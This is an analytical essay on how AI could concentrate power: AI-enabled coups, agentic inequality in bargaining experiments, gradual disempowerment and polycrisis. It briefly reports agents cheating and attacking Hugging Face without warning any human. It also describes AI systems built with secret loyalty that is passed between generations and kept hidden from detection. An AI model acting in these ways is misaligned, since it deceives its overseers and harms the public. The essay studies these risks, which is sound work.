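In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a country under threat rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots would carry out an illegal order in some situations.

Replacing soldiers with AI could make a plot much less likely to be exposed. Suppose the plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that none does so is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI model replace them and all react to the order in the same way, that chance is 99%. The real difference would be smaller, because soldiers watch what their comrades do and copies of a model can disagree, as they did when some of Google DeepMind's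 agents cheated and others objected. But today's agents are not a dependable check, since none of those that attacked Hugging Face warned a human.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to build a new generation that secretly serves that person. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until such systems ran parts of the government and the army. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that this would be very difficult to do unnoticed with a prominent system, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception that researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become easier if AI takes over the work of building AI, since fewer people would be in a position to notice.

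By one estimate, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers by 2030, each thinking as fast as a human. The estimate comes from dividing the computing power that such a company might have (10²³ operations a second) by estimates of what a human brain uses (10¹³ to 10¹⁷). The result spans a factor of 10,000 and depends on AI becoming as efficient as a brain, so it shows little more than that the number could be very large.

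The whole argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how far armies will rely on it. The argument about incentives is stronger, because leaders have obvious reasons to want loyal staff whether or not they plan a coup. This route differs from most multi-agent risks because the systems would do exactly what their controller wanted. Testing a single robot could reveal that it puts the president above the law, at least if the loyalty was not secret.

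Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. If a plot needed three separately built systems, and each had an independent 50% chance of obeying, the chance that all three would obey would be one in eight. A shared flaw would raise that chance, and a determined leader might remove some of the safeguards first.

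*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a small test of what agents do with power over other agents. Four simulated agents drew on a shared pool of resources. When they had equal power, their payoffs were almost equal. Giving one of them a dominant role reduced equality by an average of 4.1% to 20.5%, depending on the version of the game. In the most unequal version, a dominant GPT-4o-mini agent took 95.5% of what was left in the pool, while a dominant o3 agent took 20.5%. Models can therefore use the same position very differently, but behaviour in a resource-sharing game is weak evidence of whether a robot would obey an illegal order.

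### Better agents and worse ones

The idea of agentic inequality, which Hammond and colleagues raised briefly, has since received a fuller treatment. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, define it as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in their quality and number. They separate three dimensions:

- Availability: whether someone can get an agent and use it. An agent that works well only in English is of little use to someone who speaks only Amharic.
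- Quality: how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools and databases it can reach, and how it tends to behave.
- Quantity: how many agents someone can run at once. A landlord might have 500 agents search for weaknesses in tenants' contracts, while each tenant has one agent or none.

A company with better AI agents could gain power through a feedback loop. It gets slightly better terms in thousands of deals and offers a better service, which attracts more customers. It then uses their data and money to build still better agents. Smaller rivals fall behind, and people come to depend on the company because they have few alternatives.

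Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the bargaining part of this loop in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Pairs of language models negotiated the prices of real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost and only the buyer had its budget. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak, and compared prices in the 39 negotiations that every pair completed.

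| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average price, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | About 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | About 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | About 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | GPT-3.5 (weak) | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | Qwen2.5-7B (weak) | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | Qwen2.5-14B (weak) | 6.9% lower |

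A household that spent $30,000 a year through one of the weakest buyers would pay about $600 too much. The table understates the weak sellers' losses because it shows the change in price rather than profit. Their prices were 9.5% lower on average, which would remove nearly half the profit of a seller whose costs are 80% of the usual price. All the models are now old. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so homes account for most of the money, and the percentages might differ for groceries or phones.

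Weak agents also made mistakes that cost their users money. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and such mistakes were most common when the budget was small. Buyer agents with large budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

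In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded without asking anyone for approval, in four parallel versions of the market. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned about this difference only after completing a survey.

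Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people who lost out mostly seemed not to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Chance could easily produce that split, but a real, modest preference might not show up in a group this small. Participants could compare their results from all four markets, whereas a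 customer in an ordinary market would see only one result and have even less chance of noticing a loss.

The participants were volunteers from one company, which also sells the more expensive model, and the stakes were low. Still, Zhu and colleagues found a price gap in the same direction using other models and products.

In other experiments, more capable models did not always bargain better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-4o-mini buyers earned more than GPT-5.2 buyers when the product had a high retail price, because GPT-5.2 agreed to deals that left more for the seller. When delay cost the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's share of the gain fell to 37.4% at that price.

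The way people instruct their agents may also create inequality. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people differ widely in what they call "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims. If so, people given the same model would still get different results. Anthropic, by contrast, found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices or the chance of a sale.

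It is also unclear how much someone would lose by having no agent. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in bargaining games and found that the two groups gained similar amounts overall. Using an agent may even reduce a person's earnings. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports that, in mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human. There was also a gap when the label described the AI as acting for a person.

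These tests give reasonable support to the claim that better agents often get better terms. None of them tracked whether the winners went on to gain power, and a modest advantage could take a long time to have that effect. Suppose two investors start with the same wealth, and better agents raise one's return from 5% to 7% a year. That investor would take about 37 years to become twice as rich as the other. It would happen much sooner if the gains paid for even better agents. Agentic inequality is therefore a much greater danger if the loop of money, data and capability works as critics fear, but nobody has measured that loop.

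### When institutions stop needing people

Most people could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, imagined a "production web". Companies hand management decisions to AI because those that do grow faster. As their suppliers and customers automate too, the companies trade increasingly with one another, and their activities become too hard for people to follow. Shareholders enjoy the growth and regulators can't keep up. The companies eventually use up things that people need to survive, such as drinking water and farmland, although none of them set out to harm anyone.

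Like the two farms that emptied their well, each company in this story responds sensibly to what the others do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning from companies to governments and culture. They argue as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
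2. People influence these systems on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI pursues whatever the systems already reward, including things that are bad for people.
5. Problems in one system spread to others, as when companies that profit from automation use the money to influence the law.
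6. If the systems all drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to control resources or affect what happens.

For example, a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. One that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what citizens want. It could also use AI to influence them, making it harder for them to organise.

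Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If the economy tripled in size while their share fell to 25%, their total pay would rise by a quarter. People might feel better off, but they would be relatively disempowered because their spending would have much less influence on what the economy produces. If their share fell to 10% instead, their total pay would halve. People might then be absolutely disempowered, struggling to afford food and housing, especially if AI companies were bidding for the same land and energy.

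Labour's share stayed stable over the long run even as electricity, tractors and computers spread, which is also evidence against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, whereas AI might do the new work too. This is plausible if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, but much less so if it still does some important jobs badly.

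People might also keep their influence without working. Politicians pay close attention to pensioners because they vote, but pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work. Countries that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison to a world where hardly anyone works. Several are autocracies whose rulers have little need for taxpayers. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy. This suggests that the condition of a country's institutions when AI arrives could matter a great deal.

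*Gradual Disempowerment* also leaves it partly unclear who would hold the power that most people lost. If people still owned the AI companies, a small group of owners would rule. Power would pass to the AI systems only if the owners could no longer understand or overrule what the systems did. Kulveit's group considers this possible because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely.

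### How one harm could worsen another

*A polycrisis threat model for AI*, by the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), makes three claims. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and greater inequality. These harms will interact and together do much more damage than they would separately. The combined damage could be great enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through a permanent dictatorship.

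He expects the harms to interact mainly because some of them weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality and unemployment can cause unrest. Repeated emergencies can exhaust hospitals and officials, as the Covid pandemic did. Rich people may do little about problems that don't affect them, since someone who can pay for a private hospital worries less when a computer failure closes the public one. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

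Bales's account of disinformation contains a path from deception to the concentration of power:

1. AI systems produce false claims cheaply and adapt them to different audiences.
2. Some people believe the claims, and others stop trusting reliable sources.
3. Groups come to rely on different facts and can't agree on which problems are real.
4. Governments fail to limit the most powerful users of AI, for example by enforcing laws against monopolies.
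5. Those users become more powerful and use their position to prevent later attempts to limit them.

The evidence gets weaker along this path. AI can certainly produce false claims cheaply. It can also change minds in conversation, although most of the effect in the experiments with British policies faded within months. Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. The last three steps are conjectures. If each of the four steps after the first had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 6% chance, compared with 41% if each step had an 80% chance. Fairly small disagreements about each step therefore lead to large differences in the overall estimate.

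A polycrisis could also come about in other ways, so a low probability for this path would not rule one out. Harms can also limit each other. For example, a dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI carefully, which would reduce other dangers. Bales mentions this possibility but sets it aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. His model is useful for finding weak points, such as a competition authority that cannot act without public agreement, but it gives no reason to think that harms will usually make each other worse.

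### Whether many agents could spread power instead

A world with many competing agents might distribute power more evenly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. A shopping agent could compare prices at 40 shops and ignore the advertisements at the top of a search page. Agents could also draft policy proposals for small campaign groups or help people claim benefits they didn't know about.

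The number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people who control them. If ten million households used agents from three companies, those companies could change how all ten million behaved. Patchwork AGI would likewise spread power only if different people controlled its parts. Freely downloadable models reduce dependence on AI companies, but Sharp and colleagues point out that users still need computing power and technical skill. Their agents also need access to databases, payment systems and other services, whose owners can refuse access or charge for it.

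Agents can also concentrate a market and benefit its customers at the same time. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports simulations of markets like car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. AI buyers tended to choose the cheapest seller, so a single seller made a much larger share of the sales than in a similar experiment with people. But prices usually settled between 2.7 and 4.7, against 5.2 to 5.8 in the human markets, and buyers gained more in all but two of the conditions. These low prices depend on rivals staying in business, because a real company that drove them out could raise its prices later.

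Another objection is that cheap agents may help the weakest people most. People who cannot afford a lawyer or an accountant have more to gain from an AI substitute than those who already employ one. In several studies of AI at work, the least experienced staff improved the most, and ChatGPT has spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries. However, Sharp and colleagues note that the people in those studies used AI as a tool and still did much of the work themselves. The results may not apply to agents that do whole jobs, and a company with such agents might hire fewer inexperienced staff.

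The bargaining results suggest that guaranteeing everyone an agent of a minimum standard would help. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a user of Qwen2.5-14B lost about half as much as a user of GPT-3.5, both as a buyer and as a seller, although neither had the best model. A government could therefore reduce the harm without giving everyone the most powerful agent. It could run a public agent or subsidise private ones, though a single public supplier could become a monopoly. Another proposal would let agents deal only with agents of similar ability, but that would be hard to enforce and would rule out many useful trades.

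Institutions also adapt. American authorities brought a case against RealPage within a few years of its software becoming widespread, and the company agreed to stop using competitors' private data. But the settlement did not cover separate pricing programs, and Germany's rule against frequent price rises may have made petrol more expensive. Institutions are more likely to cope when a harm builds slowly and leaves the courts and legislature intact. They would be much less help after a coup, and gradual disempowerment would weaken the institutions people would need to respond.

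Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there will be more time than many of these scenarios assume. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the *diffusion* of those products through the economy. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because law and caution limit the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it.

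This is a good objection to any forecast of what AI will replace that is based only on what AI can do. It applies best to gradual disempowerment, which requires AI to replace people across most of society. A coup would require replacing far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening, and armies under threat may automate faster than hospitals or schools. Slow diffusion could also make agentic inequality worse for a while, if large companies learn to use agents years before their customers do.

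### What experts and official assessments say

Surveys of experts give little direct help, because most cover when AI will reach some level of ability or how worrying a scenario is. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. More than 70% of this group chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and a similar share did so for AI worsening economic inequality.

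These answers show that worry about power is common among AI researchers, but not how likely the researchers thought either outcome was, since a person can be extremely concerned about something they consider improbable. The two scenarios also did not mention interacting agents. Many respondents were experts in machine learning rather than in coups, markets or political institutions. Those who cared most about AI's effects may also have been more willing to take part.

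The same survey shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. The researchers' combined median date for when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also dates from 2023, before most of the agents in the experiments on bargaining and teamwork existed.

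Official assessments cover parts of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, on which Bales draws, discusses how AI could increase income inequality, benefit mainly a few countries, and allow a few companies to dominate the market. It supports the view that resources for building AI are already concentrated, but this does not show that interactions between agents will concentrate power further.

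Expert surveys could be more useful if they asked about events that people can later check. For example, researchers could ask for the probability that, by 2035, one company's models will power more than half of the AI agents governments use, or that an army will deploy armed robots that accept orders from one person without a second approval. They could put the same questions to political scientists, economists, military officers and AI researchers, and report each group's answers separately.
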